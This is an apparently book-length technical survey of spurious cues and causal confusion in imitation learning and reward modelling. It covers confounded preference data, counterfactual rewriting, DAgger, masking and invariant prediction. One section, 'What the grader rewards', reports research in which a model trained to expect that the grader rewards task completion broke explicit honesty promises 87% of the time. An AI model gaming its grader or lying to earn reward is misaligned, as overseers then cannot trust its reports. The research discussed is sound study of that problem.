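Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the conditions under which recorded choices reveal the effect of an answer's features. They treat the prompt x and the two answers y and y′ as a treatment that someone assigns to a rater, much as a doctor assigns a drug, and the rater's choice L as the outcome. The aim is to justify this equation:

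E[ L(x; y, y′) ] = E[ L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ ]

The left side is the average choice if everyone in the population had to judge this prompt and these answers. The right side is the average choice among the people who actually judged them. The two are equal under three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the rater would make if assigned those texts.
- Unconfoundedness: no hidden confounder links the texts a rater sees to what the rater prefers.
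- Positivity: the data have full support, here over every combination of prompt and answers.

No dataset satisfies positivity for whole texts, because there are too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a smaller set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and tone, captures everything that affects the reward. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of these features. A dataset that lacks a particular formal answer about cooking can still support a prediction about that answer if it contains formal answers and cooking answers in enough combinations.

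The second assumption fails when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose that experts are 10% of users, and that 90% of their questions are specialised, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Experts then write half of all specialised questions. If 90% of experts and 20% of other users prefer a technical answer, the recorded preference for technical answers to specialised questions is 55%. It would be 27% if the questions had been assigned to users at random.

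Collecting more comparisons in the same way would only make the 55% figure more precise. The figure is right for a chatbot whose specialised questions keep coming from the same mix of users, but it becomes wrong when the mix changes, for example when a hospital offers the chatbot to its patients.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding with a public dataset called HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged the helpfulness of answers to ordinary requests and others judged the harmlessness of answers to provocative ones. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the swapped combinations (helpfulness on provocative requests and harmlessness on ordinary ones), which let the pair vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of request. When the two always matched in training, as in the original dataset, all three reward models tested scored below 55% on the swapped combinations,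 where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more swapped combinations.

A model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each aim outperformed one that received the aim as an extra input. Adding an adversary like the one Wen and colleagues used, here trained to predict the rater's aim, helped further, especially when the confounding was strong. But all three models used each rater's aim, which real users seldom state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from users' histories or asking users for their reasons, and they prefer assigning prompts at random to relying on a more sophisticated network.

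### Larger preference sets and larger reward models

As with demonstrations, more comparisons can help if the missing combinations are rare, but not if they are absent. Collecting more HH-RLHF comparisons under the original rules would add no swapped combinations.

Another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments tests the case where the combinations are rare but not absent. They scored each answer for truthfulness and instruction following, and set the true reward to a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They then trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons without giving them either score. A comparison shows how much each feature counts only if one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of such comparisons is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives the counts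 in the second column.

| Correlation in training | Training comparisons where the features conflict | Accuracy on similar test pairs | Accuracy where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7,500 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,050 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 4,430 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 2,150 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder to judge even when the features are uncorrelated, so the best measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy on these pairs from 64.5% to 57.8%. Ordinary test accuracy hardly reflects this harm. The problem is realistic, since the features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset.

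Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the fall as a statistical problem that unlimited data could solve. At a correlation of 0.9, about 52,000 comparisons would contain 7,500 conflicting ones, as many as the uncorrelated set has. But they didn't vary the size of the training set, so it is unclear whether 52,000 would be enough. In the two-input braking model, the weights depended on the share of frames where the cue was wrong, not on the number of such frames.

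Some evidence suggests that larger reward models are harder to mislead. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained ordinary reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, as baselines for their own method. On a set of difficult chat questions, the 2-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 38.3% of the time, the 7-billion model 46.3%, and the 9-billion model 58.9%. The smallest model scored well below 50%, which suggests that it was following some feature that pointed to the worse answer. But the 9-billion model was instruction-tuned and the 7-billion model came from a different family, so size wasn't the only difference.

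The commercial chatbots in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit are evidence against relying on larger models. They were among the most capable models of their time, yet they preferred flattery much more strongly than the small reward models did. This isn't a clean test of size, because the chatbots were trained differently and weren't built mainly to score answers. The audit's main results also average reward models of different sizes together. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model on nested sets of comparisons and run the same rewritten pairs through all of them.

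### Training on counterfactual answers

If the training data lack answers that separate a feature from quality, a language model can write them. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They then rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, so that only the loser had it. Further training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

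Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per feature, the changes for length, lists and flattery could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, which is likely because the answer with the feature is always the rejected one in the new pairs. This teaches the model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it.

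The averages suggest that the training mostly corrected how often the models preferred a feature, and did little to teach them when people prefer it. The gap between the models' skew and people's fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But this gap misses disagreements that go in opposite directions and cancel out. A rough measure of those, the miscalibration minus the gap, rose from 18.9 to 22.5 points.

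Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to train reward models without having to name the spurious features in advance. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide between answers to a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Crome also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. Two answers about exercise are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, even if one is longer and neater. For these pairs the training penalty is

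−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. A network could satisfy these pairs by learning to recognise an irrelevant answer, without becoming any less fond of length in relevant ones. In practice, adding tie pairs improved results on both of the benchmarks that Srivastava and colleagues used.

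The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The figures show the percentage of RewardBench comparisons each reward model got right.

| Base model | All categories: ordinary | RRM | Crome | Difficult chat: ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 53.6 |
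| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |

Crome had the best average in every row, but RRM did better on difficult chat with the two larger models. Much of Crome's advantage came from safety questions, where it beat RRM by 10.9 points with the largest model. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model also beat the 2-billion-parameter model with Crome in both columns, so moving to the larger model raised scores more than using Crome did.

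A second benchmark, reWordBench, tests whether models stay accurate after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. When trained with Crome, a version of the largest model that compares answers directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But the changes reduced its accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on reWordBench therefore came from higher accuracy before the changes, and only a little from losing less accuracy after them.

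Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 32 answers to a prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Crome's choice won 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's won 21.9%, with the rest tied. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this kind of language model to be biased, so people might have seen a smaller difference.

They prove that their method can recover the true reward when the rewrites are perfect and changing a real quality never changes a spurious one. They acknowledge that real answers violate the second condition, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The tie pairs are meant to deal with this, but the proof doesn't cover them. The method also depends on the language model's list of qualities. If the list omits something people care about, such as warmth, the rewritten pairs won't teach the reward model to value it.

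### What the grader rewards

What the grader rewards is a cue that holds in every task used for reinforcement learning. The grader is the process that scores a model's output, so this evidence concerns reinforcement learning, not demonstrations. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier version from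 the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The usual remedy is to add tasks where the cue and the goal call for different behavior, but Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on the new tasks too. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like this more common. The o3 result may not hold for every model, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect.

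### Features that raters value

An audit can show that a feature raises an answer's score, but not that this is a mistake. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, so there was little to correct if human choice is the standard. Training the models to penalise lists moved them further from people's judgements.

Whether a feature is desirable can also depend on the request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. Suppose people always prefer the shorter of two summaries and the longer of two stories, and an audit uses equal numbers of each. People's skew towards length is then 50%, the same as that of a reward model that ignores length. Measuring skew separately for each kind of request would reveal the difference.

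Raters can also value something that they would reject on reflection. Someone who can't check the facts in two answers may choose the one that sounds more confident. The confident tone then causes the choice, so, unlike the brake light, it isn't a spurious cue. Calling this preference a fault requires a standard other than the raters' choices, such as a check of the facts. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such a standard when they tested vagueness on scientific questions. They argued that these questions need precise, detailed answers and that preferring vague ones would be a clear flaw.

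## Trials of expert queries and of practice in the environment

An engineer can test what a driver responds to by setting up a situation that the recordings lack and asking what the driver would do, just as one can test raters by lengthening a chatbot's answer and asking them to choose again. A few of the driver's answers can be more informative than thousands of recorded frames if the engineer picks situations where the candidate explanations of the driver's behaviour predict different actions.

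### Three inputs and eight explanations

Suppose a learner sees a pedestrian, the dashboard brake light and a crossing sign. Each may or may not cause the driver to brake, which gives 2³ = 8 possible sets of causes. For simplicity, assume that the driver brakes whenever at least one true cause is present.

| Candidate causes | All three present | Pedestrian only | Light only | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
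| None | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian | brake | brake | go | go |
| Light | brake | go | brake | go |
| Sign | brake | go | go | brake |
| Pedestrian and light | brake | brake | brake | go |
| Pedestrian and sign | brake | brake | go | brake |
| Light and sign | brake | go | brake | brake |
| All three | brake | brake | brake | brake |

If the three inputs always appear and disappear together in the recordings, the recordings rule out only "none", and another thousand hours of them would leave the same seven candidates. Asking whether the driver would brake for a pedestrian with no light or sign present splits the eight candidates into two groups of four. If the driver would brake for the pedestrian alone, but not for the light alone or the sign alone, only "pedestrian" remains. A yes-or-no answer can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half the candidates, so no method can guarantee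 getting from eight to one in fewer than three questions.

A learner can't find out from expert queries whether a cue matters unless the queries vary it independently of the true cause. If the light is on in every queried situation with a pedestrian and off in every other, the rules "pedestrian", "light" and "pedestrian and light" predict the same answers, even after a million queries. Similarly, an expert could label every possible arrangement of books for the bookshelf robot, but if the wall behind them is always white, the labels provide no evidence about whether its colour matters.

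### How many experiments a causal graph needs

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find which of N variables directly cause which others. In each experiment, a researcher sets some of the variables at random and observes the rest. Randomising a variable reveals what it influences but hides what influences it, because the random draw replaces its usual causes. If an engineer switches the brake light on and off at random and the driver's braking doesn't change, either braking controls the light or the two have no direct connection. Watching the car with the light working normally can show which is true. Randomising both the light and the braking in the same experiment reveals nothing about the connection between them.

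If the researcher can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no fewer will do. If the researcher can randomise any number at once, the figure falls to log₂N + 1, rounded down. For a thousand variables, that means 10 experiments instead of 999. The saving comes from randomising half the variables, then half of each half, and so on, so that every pair is eventually split between a randomised variable and an observed one. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the case where equipment limits the researcher to k variables at once, with k below N/2:

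(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂k

With 16 variables and a limit of four, this gives seven experiments.

These bounds assume that no hidden variable influences two observed variables, that there are no feedback loops or selection bias, and that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence exactly. Each "experiment" is therefore a series of trials rather than a single question.

An imitator only has to find which inputs directly affect the expert's action, not the full causal graph. One experiment would be enough to find them if the engineer randomised every input at once and left the expert free to act. This is possible in some simulators, but nobody can make pedestrians, speeds and road signs vary independently on a real street.

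### One network for every set of inputs

De Haan and colleagues turned the search through candidate causes into an algorithm. They represent a candidate set as a mask G, a list with a 1 for each input that the policy may use and a 0 for each input it may not. A single network f then provides a policy for every mask:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input in X by its entry in the mask, which sets the forbidden inputs to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. Training uses the ordinary recordings and draws a new mask at random each time, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the inputs.

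The recordings can't determine which mask is right, so the next stage collects new evidence. The version with expert queries has four steps:

1. Run the network in the environment, choosing a random mask for each episode, and save the states it reaches.
2. Give each state a disagreement score, D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))]. Here π_mix is the average policy over all masks, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
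3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Score the masks by how well they predict the expert's answers, and keep the best one.

In the three-input example, with all eight masks equally likely, the disagreement score is 0.69 for a pedestrian alone, 0.38 when all three inputs are present and 0 on an empty road. The algorithm would therefore query the expert about the pedestrian alone before the familiar situation.

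The other version replaces expert queries with practice in the environment. It runs a masked policy for an episode, records the total reward, and makes masks like the successful ones more likely in later episodes. De Haan and colleagues suggest it for cases where nobody can put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner might reach. But the car still has to drive with bad masks, and somebody has to be able to measure how well each drive went, so in practice this version suits simulators.

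Thirty inputs allow over a billion masks, too many to try individually. Both versions therefore assume that a mask's score is the sum of separate contributions from its inputs, and they estimate these contributions by linear regression. This approximation can identify the right inputs even when they are useful only together. Suppose a policy scores 1 if its mask includes both position and velocity, and 0 otherwise. Across the four possible masks, including either input raises the average score by 0.5, so the method keeps both.

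### Results with the previous action as the cue

De Haan and colleagues tested the method on the tasks where they had added the previous action to the input. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the correct causes through practice in the environment. After tens of episodes, the policy performed almost as well as the control policy, whose input had never included the previous action.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards a policy for behaviour that a second network can't tell apart from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well as the masked network on Hopper. Its training curves were about the same with and without the previous action, so the cue didn't seem to mislead it. It may have been slower because it had to learn the whole behaviour by practice, while the masked network had already learned most of it from the recordings.

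The version with expert queries closed only part of the gap to the control policy, but it used very few queries. DAgger, by Ross and colleagues, needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

This comparison suits the masking method unusually well because the fault lay in a single input that a mask could remove cleanly, and the method searched only for faults of that kind. Spencer and colleagues also found that a well-trained clone on MountainCar did no worse with the previous action as an input than without it, so better training might have made the queries unnecessary on that task.

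Because Atari images don't come with a list of meaningful inputs, De Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers that each represent a separate feature. They used 30 numbers per frame for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Playing from the compressed frames lowered performance somewhat even without the added digit. Practice in the environment removed the remaining harm in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. To check what the method had rejected in Pong, the researchers replaced the rejected numbers with random ones and turned the result back into images. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

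### Where the queries failed

Expert queries didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for example, many moves are harmless while the ball is far away, but one wrong move near the paddle can lose the point. A mask that agrees with the expert in most of the queried frames could still produce a bad player. Choosing the frames where the masks disagree most doesn't solve this, because they may disagree most where the choice of action hardly matters.

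The method also depends on separating the cue from the true causes. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by applying a random rotation to the three inputs (position, velocity and previous action), so each new input mixed all three. No mask could remove the previous action without also removing some information about position and velocity. After 20 expert queries, the average reward was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the original ones. After 30 episodes of practice, the averages were −145 and −137. Mixing the inputs reduced the reward less with practice than with expert queries, but a camera image mixes its causes far more thoroughly than this rotation does.

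### Letting the learner drive

DAgger repeatedly retrains a policy with new expert answers, without searching for causes. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. It then lets that policy act, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reaches, adds these answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on all the data so far. After several rounds, it returns the policy that does best on validation data. The expert can also take control for some steps in the early rounds, when a poor policy might otherwise spend its time in useless states.

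In the brake-light example, querying the expert about frames from the policy's own driving can weaken the cue. The light was wrong in 100 of the 10,000 recorded frames, and recording another 10,000 would leave that share at 1%. Suppose instead that the light-following policy drives for 10,000 frames in a simulator, past 50 hazards lasting 20 frames each. The light stays off throughout, but the expert answers "brake" in the 1,000 hazard frames. The light is then wrong in 1,100 of the 20,000 combined frames, or 5.5%. In the two-input braking model, this lowers the final weight on the light from 2.3 to 1.4. Later rounds would lower it further if the policy still braked too late.

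Ross and colleagues compared more demonstrations with DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. A human expert steered, and a simple linear model learned from small images. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames. When the expert drove every lap, more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The experiment directly compares samples from the same situations with samples from states that the learner reaches, although nobody planted a spurious cue.

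The same pattern appeared in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle, and adding more recordings didn't help. DAgger raised the average distance travelled to about 3,000, on stages around 4,200 to 4,300 long. The inputs included Mario's last six actions, so latching onto these may have been part of the problem, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of being in an unfamiliar position.

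A smaller experiment on handwriting is more informative about a cue that is useful but unreliable. A model read words one letter at a time and could use its guess at the previous letter as a cue to the next. Without that cue, it got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised accuracy to 83.6%, and training with the model's own guesses, as DAgger does, raised it to 85.5%. Training with its own guesses probably taught the model how much to rely on a cue that was sometimes wrong. This required no extra labeling, because the dataset already contained the right answer for every letter.

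DAgger's guarantee builds on the linear bound for errors in the learner's own states:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

J is the total cost of an episode of length T, and u is the most that one mistake can add to that cost. O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with T. The term ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in the class, measured on the states from all N rounds. The result holds after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it applies to the best of the trained policies, which may not be the last one.

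Extra rounds can't reduce ε_N below the lowest error the policy class allows. If a hidden cause leaves the best available policy wrong in 10% of states, then with T = 100 and u = 1 the uTε_N term stays at 10 however often the expert answers. On-policy training still succeeds in the causal bandit, because the learner's history gradually reveals what the expert knew. DAgger can also miss a cue that the learner's actions don't affect, such as the wall colour in the bookshelf task.

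### Paying for the expert's time

Shao and colleagues object that many applications have no expert who can answer questions during training. Where there is one, the value of asking depends on how the expert's effort is measured. Foster and colleagues' finding that on-policy data have no general advantage measures it in whole trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that interaction can have an advantage if effort is measured in labelled states. Its algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy and asks the expert about one state from the run. This takes fewer labels than cloning when the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss in performance.

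Neither measure of labeling effort fits every expert. A person who is already driving can supply the next hundred labels with little extra effort, but the same person, when shown an isolated state, has to work out the situation from scratch before judging it.

Since 2025, several teams have used this approach to train language models as agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The expert is usually a stronger model, so its cost is easy to measure. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start fixing a software bug, then handed the task to an expert model at a random point within the first 30 turns. They kept the runs that passed the software's tests and trained the student only on the expert's part of those runs.

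On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this gave a relative improvement over training with full expert runs of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The comparison with other teams' models is less clear. In the researchers' own tests, the larger model solved 40.0% of problems and a rival trained on about as many full demonstrations solved 36.4%, but the rival's developers had reported 40.2% for it.

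Lauffer and colleagues also had to remove runs in which the student repeated itself, for example by issuing the same command three times in a row. Training on these runs badly degraded the model, even when the runs succeeded. The states a student reaches are therefore not always good training data, because training on histories filled with copies of one command can reinforce the student's habit of repetition.

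*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares adding more full demonstrations with letting the teacher model take over the student's runs for a few turns. It counts all of the teacher's output, including answers that the researchers later discard. The short takeovers beat the best result from full demonstrations with 20% less teacher output on HotpotQA, where the task is to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and with 83% less on a set of command-line tasks. In another test on HotpotQA, using the teacher only on runs that the student had failed gave about the same accuracy as using it on all runs, with 30% less teacher output.

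Very short takeovers can be wasteful because the teacher has to read the whole history before its first answer. Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens (word fragments) and each answer is 500. If output costs five times as much as new input, and already processed input costs a tenth as much as new input, three separate one-turn takeovers cost as much as 67,500 tokens of new input. One three-turn takeover costs as much as about 32,500, ignoring the environment's replies. On HotpotQA, the gains levelled off after two or three teacher turns.

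*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixed teacher and student turns within each run. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this consistently worked better on software tasks than training on demonstrations alone or either of two methods that train on the student's own attempts.

None of these experiments planted a spurious cue. They are good evidence that a stronger model often helps a student more by addressing the student's own mistakes than by providing further perfect runs. But the student may have learned to recover from errors without relying any less on misleading inputs.

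### Fifty rounds of fresh preferences

Similarly, when a policy exploits a fault in a learned reward, a rater can compare the policy's new behaviour with something better. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten trajectories from the newest policy with one another and with the original trajectories, added these comparisons to the dataset, and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. Even with the smallest original set, of 40 trajectories, this would add 445 comparisons per round. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still did badly on the true task.

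This result is surprising, because a robot that spins its arm should lose comparisons with one that reaches the target, and those comparisons vary the cue. Several explanations are possible. The ten new trajectories in a round may all show nearly the same bad behaviour, so a network could learn to penalise that behaviour but not similar faults. The retraining was short and each policy started from the previous one, so it may have kept behaving much as before even if the reward improved. Some rewards also depend on rules that the network had failed to learn from any amount of data, such as what counts as a scratch.

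Checking whether the final reward ranked a good policy above the trained one would show whether the reward or the policy was still at fault. Tien and colleagues describe the trial as preliminary, and in the same paper they recommend interactive data collection as a promising remedy. The trial is still a clear counterexample to the idea that new data from the learner's own behaviour always corrects a learned reward.

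### Choosing where the demonstrations start

An engineer who can't interrupt the expert may still be able to choose where each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use random starting states to find inputs that the policy should ignore. Choosing the starting state at random makes it independent of other conditions at the first step. Later in an episode, almost everything is correlated because it shares a past.

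In the driving example, the engineer would start the car at random distances from a pedestrian. The distance predicts whether the driver soon brakes, but not whether the brake light is on at the first step, because the driver hasn't acted yet. The method keeps an input only if some part of the starting state correlates with both that input and the expert's actions over the next few steps, so it masks the brake light.

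Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations the test almost surely never masks an input that truly influences the expert. They assume, among other things, that the causal structure stays the same over time and that the expert responds only to information about the underlying state. However, the test can also keep inputs that the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a speedometer reading even if the driver never looked at it, because the reading depends on speed and speed affects braking.

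The method was tested on images from two simulated tasks, each with a coloured marker that revealed the previous action. In CartPole, the marker was a square that changed from green to red, and in Reacher it was a dot that moved like a joystick. The masked policies did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. In CartPole, masking worked nearly as well as covering the marker by hand. It fell short of that in Reacher, probably because the β-VAE hadn't fully separated the marker from the rest of the image. This is the same weakness that appeared with the rotated inputs in MountainCar.

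The method needs no reward and no answers about isolated states, but an expert still has to record new demonstrations from starting states they might never choose, such as a car already close to a pedestrian.

### Choosing among existing recordings

Some methods described as "active" choose which existing recordings to train on or show to a rater, but create no new situations. This can help if the recordings include a few cases where the cue does not match the cause, but if they include none, no selection will reveal the problem. For example, if the light is wrong in 1% of frames, sampling those frames 99 times as often makes it wrong in half of the training examples, and its final weight in the two-input model falls to zero.

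*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from fixed recordings of actions and rewards. Because the agents had no information identifying the cue, the researchers had them sample more often from moments where their predictions had a large error, or where several copies of the network disagreed about the value of an action.

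In a small traffic simulation, a yellow tile lit up whenever the vehicle ahead was blocked, and obeying the tile was the right choice in 98% of the data. With ordinary sampling, training took four times as many steps to reach the same performance as it did without the tile. Active sampling removed most of this delay. In a maze task with 6,000 episodes where the goal was in one corner and 200 where it was anywhere, active sampling halved the training time but led to about the same final performance. The exceptions were already in the data, and the policy eventually learned from them with ordinary sampling too.

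Active sampling made a bigger difference to the final result in the racing game Enduro, with the previous action printed on the screen as a digit. The best reward was about 40% higher than with ordinary sampling. Gupta and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that active sampling from 70% of it beat ordinary sampling from all of it. They conclude that collecting more data with the same skew is unlikely to resolve causal confusion. In their results, though, more data also helped ordinary sampling, whose reward rose from 470 to 660 over three dataset sizes. Active sampling may also improve play when there is no digit, so some of the gain may not come from ignoring the digit.

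One study tested the printed digit on agents that learned from rewards in 20 Atari games and found clear confusion in only a few. GABRIL's clones of human players scored lower with the digit in all 15 games tested. The two studies used different games, data and training methods, but the contrast suggests that learning from rewards may offer some protection that copying actions doesn't.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* applies a related idea to raters. Its method, IMPEC, picks a recorded trajectory whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then asks a rater to compare it with others in an ordered list until it finds the trajectory's place. With a reliable rater, this takes about seven comparisons for a list of 100, and the position shows how the trajectory ranks against all the others. Because the trajectories are already recorded,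 the method collects new preferences but no data from new situations.

The table gives the average true return over five runs on six gridworld tasks. All methods were allowed the same number of comparisons. The "single pairs" method also picks informative comparisons but doesn't build a ranked list.

| Task | Standard method | Single pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
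| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

IMPEC did better mainly because its reward model learned entirely the wrong goal in fewer runs. Each task had only five runs, and the paper describes its statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Picking informative single pairs did worse than the standard method in four of the six tasks, so the ranked list may matter more than the choice of trajectories. However, one wrong comparison by a careless rater can misplace a trajectory relative to many others in the list.

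## Trials of added variety, masking and explanations in the training data

A team that has no expert to consult and can't run its policy during training has to put the missing information into the training data beforehand. One easy addition is a note of the conditions in which each recording was made. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, showed how such notes can be used to identify causes even without a planned experiment.

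### Causes that predict equally well everywhere

Their method relies on the fact that if a learner knows all the direct causes of an action, the probability of that action stays the same when other things in the world change. The relationship between a spurious cue and the action can change.

Suppose a driver brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian. In recordings from a village, pedestrians appear in 10% of frames, and the brake light matches the driver's action in 99% of them. In recordings from a city, pedestrians appear in 30% of frames, and the car has a faulty light that matches in only 80%. The table shows how often the driver brakes, given what the learner knows:

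| What the learner knows | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% |
| The light is on | 92% | 63% |
| There is a pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
| There is a pedestrian and the light is on | 100% | 100% |

Peters and colleagues test every set of inputs and keep the sets that predict the action the same way in every environment. They report only the inputs that all of these sets share. Here "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and light" pass, so the method reports the pedestrian. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that the reported list contains only true causes. This guarantee assumes that no hidden confounder affects the action and that the environments don't change how the driver reacts. A driver who is more cautious in the city would violate the second assumption.

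If pedestrians were equally common in both places, the empty set would pass too, so no input would belong to every passing set and the method would report no causes. It would also report none if the light always matched the driver's action in both cars, because "light" would pass as well as "pedestrian", however many such cars there were. Merging the village and city recordings into one unlabelled dataset also removes the information the method needs.

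The number of sets of inputs to test doubles with each added input, and a single pixel is rarely a meaningful cause. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-workers proposed in 2019, adapts the idea to neural networks by training a network to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

### More cues than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the correct answer, while the relation for d others varies between environments. Even with unlimited samples from each of E environments, the best solution under IRM in the linear case ignores the varying features only when E is greater than d.

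An example with two cues and two cars shows why. Suppose the brake light predicts braking better in car A than in car B, and the engine sound predicts it better in car B. Let each cue average +m when the driver brakes and −m otherwise, with noise of variance 1. For the light, m is 1 in car A and 0.5 in car B, and for the sound it is the reverse. The combination (light + sound)/√2 then averages ±1.06 in both cars, so it predicts braking equally well in each, which neither cue does alone.

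If the driver brakes half the time and the true cause alone gives 84% accuracy, adding this combination of cues raises accuracy to 93% in both cars. IRM therefore selects the policy that uses it. In a car where both cues point the wrong way, that policy's accuracy falls to 47%. Data from a third car in which both cues were weak would have exposed the problem, but more hours of driving in cars A and B would not.

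Camera images can contain far more incidental features than there are training environments. For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that comes very close to satisfying IRM and ignores the incidental features on nearly all the training data, but uses them again in sufficiently different environments. This doesn't prove that training would find that predictor. They also point out that if the training environments covered the full range of variation, ordinary training should work about as well as IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training even on very simple problems, and that it is extremely sensitive to sampling.

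### Copies of the pole's angle

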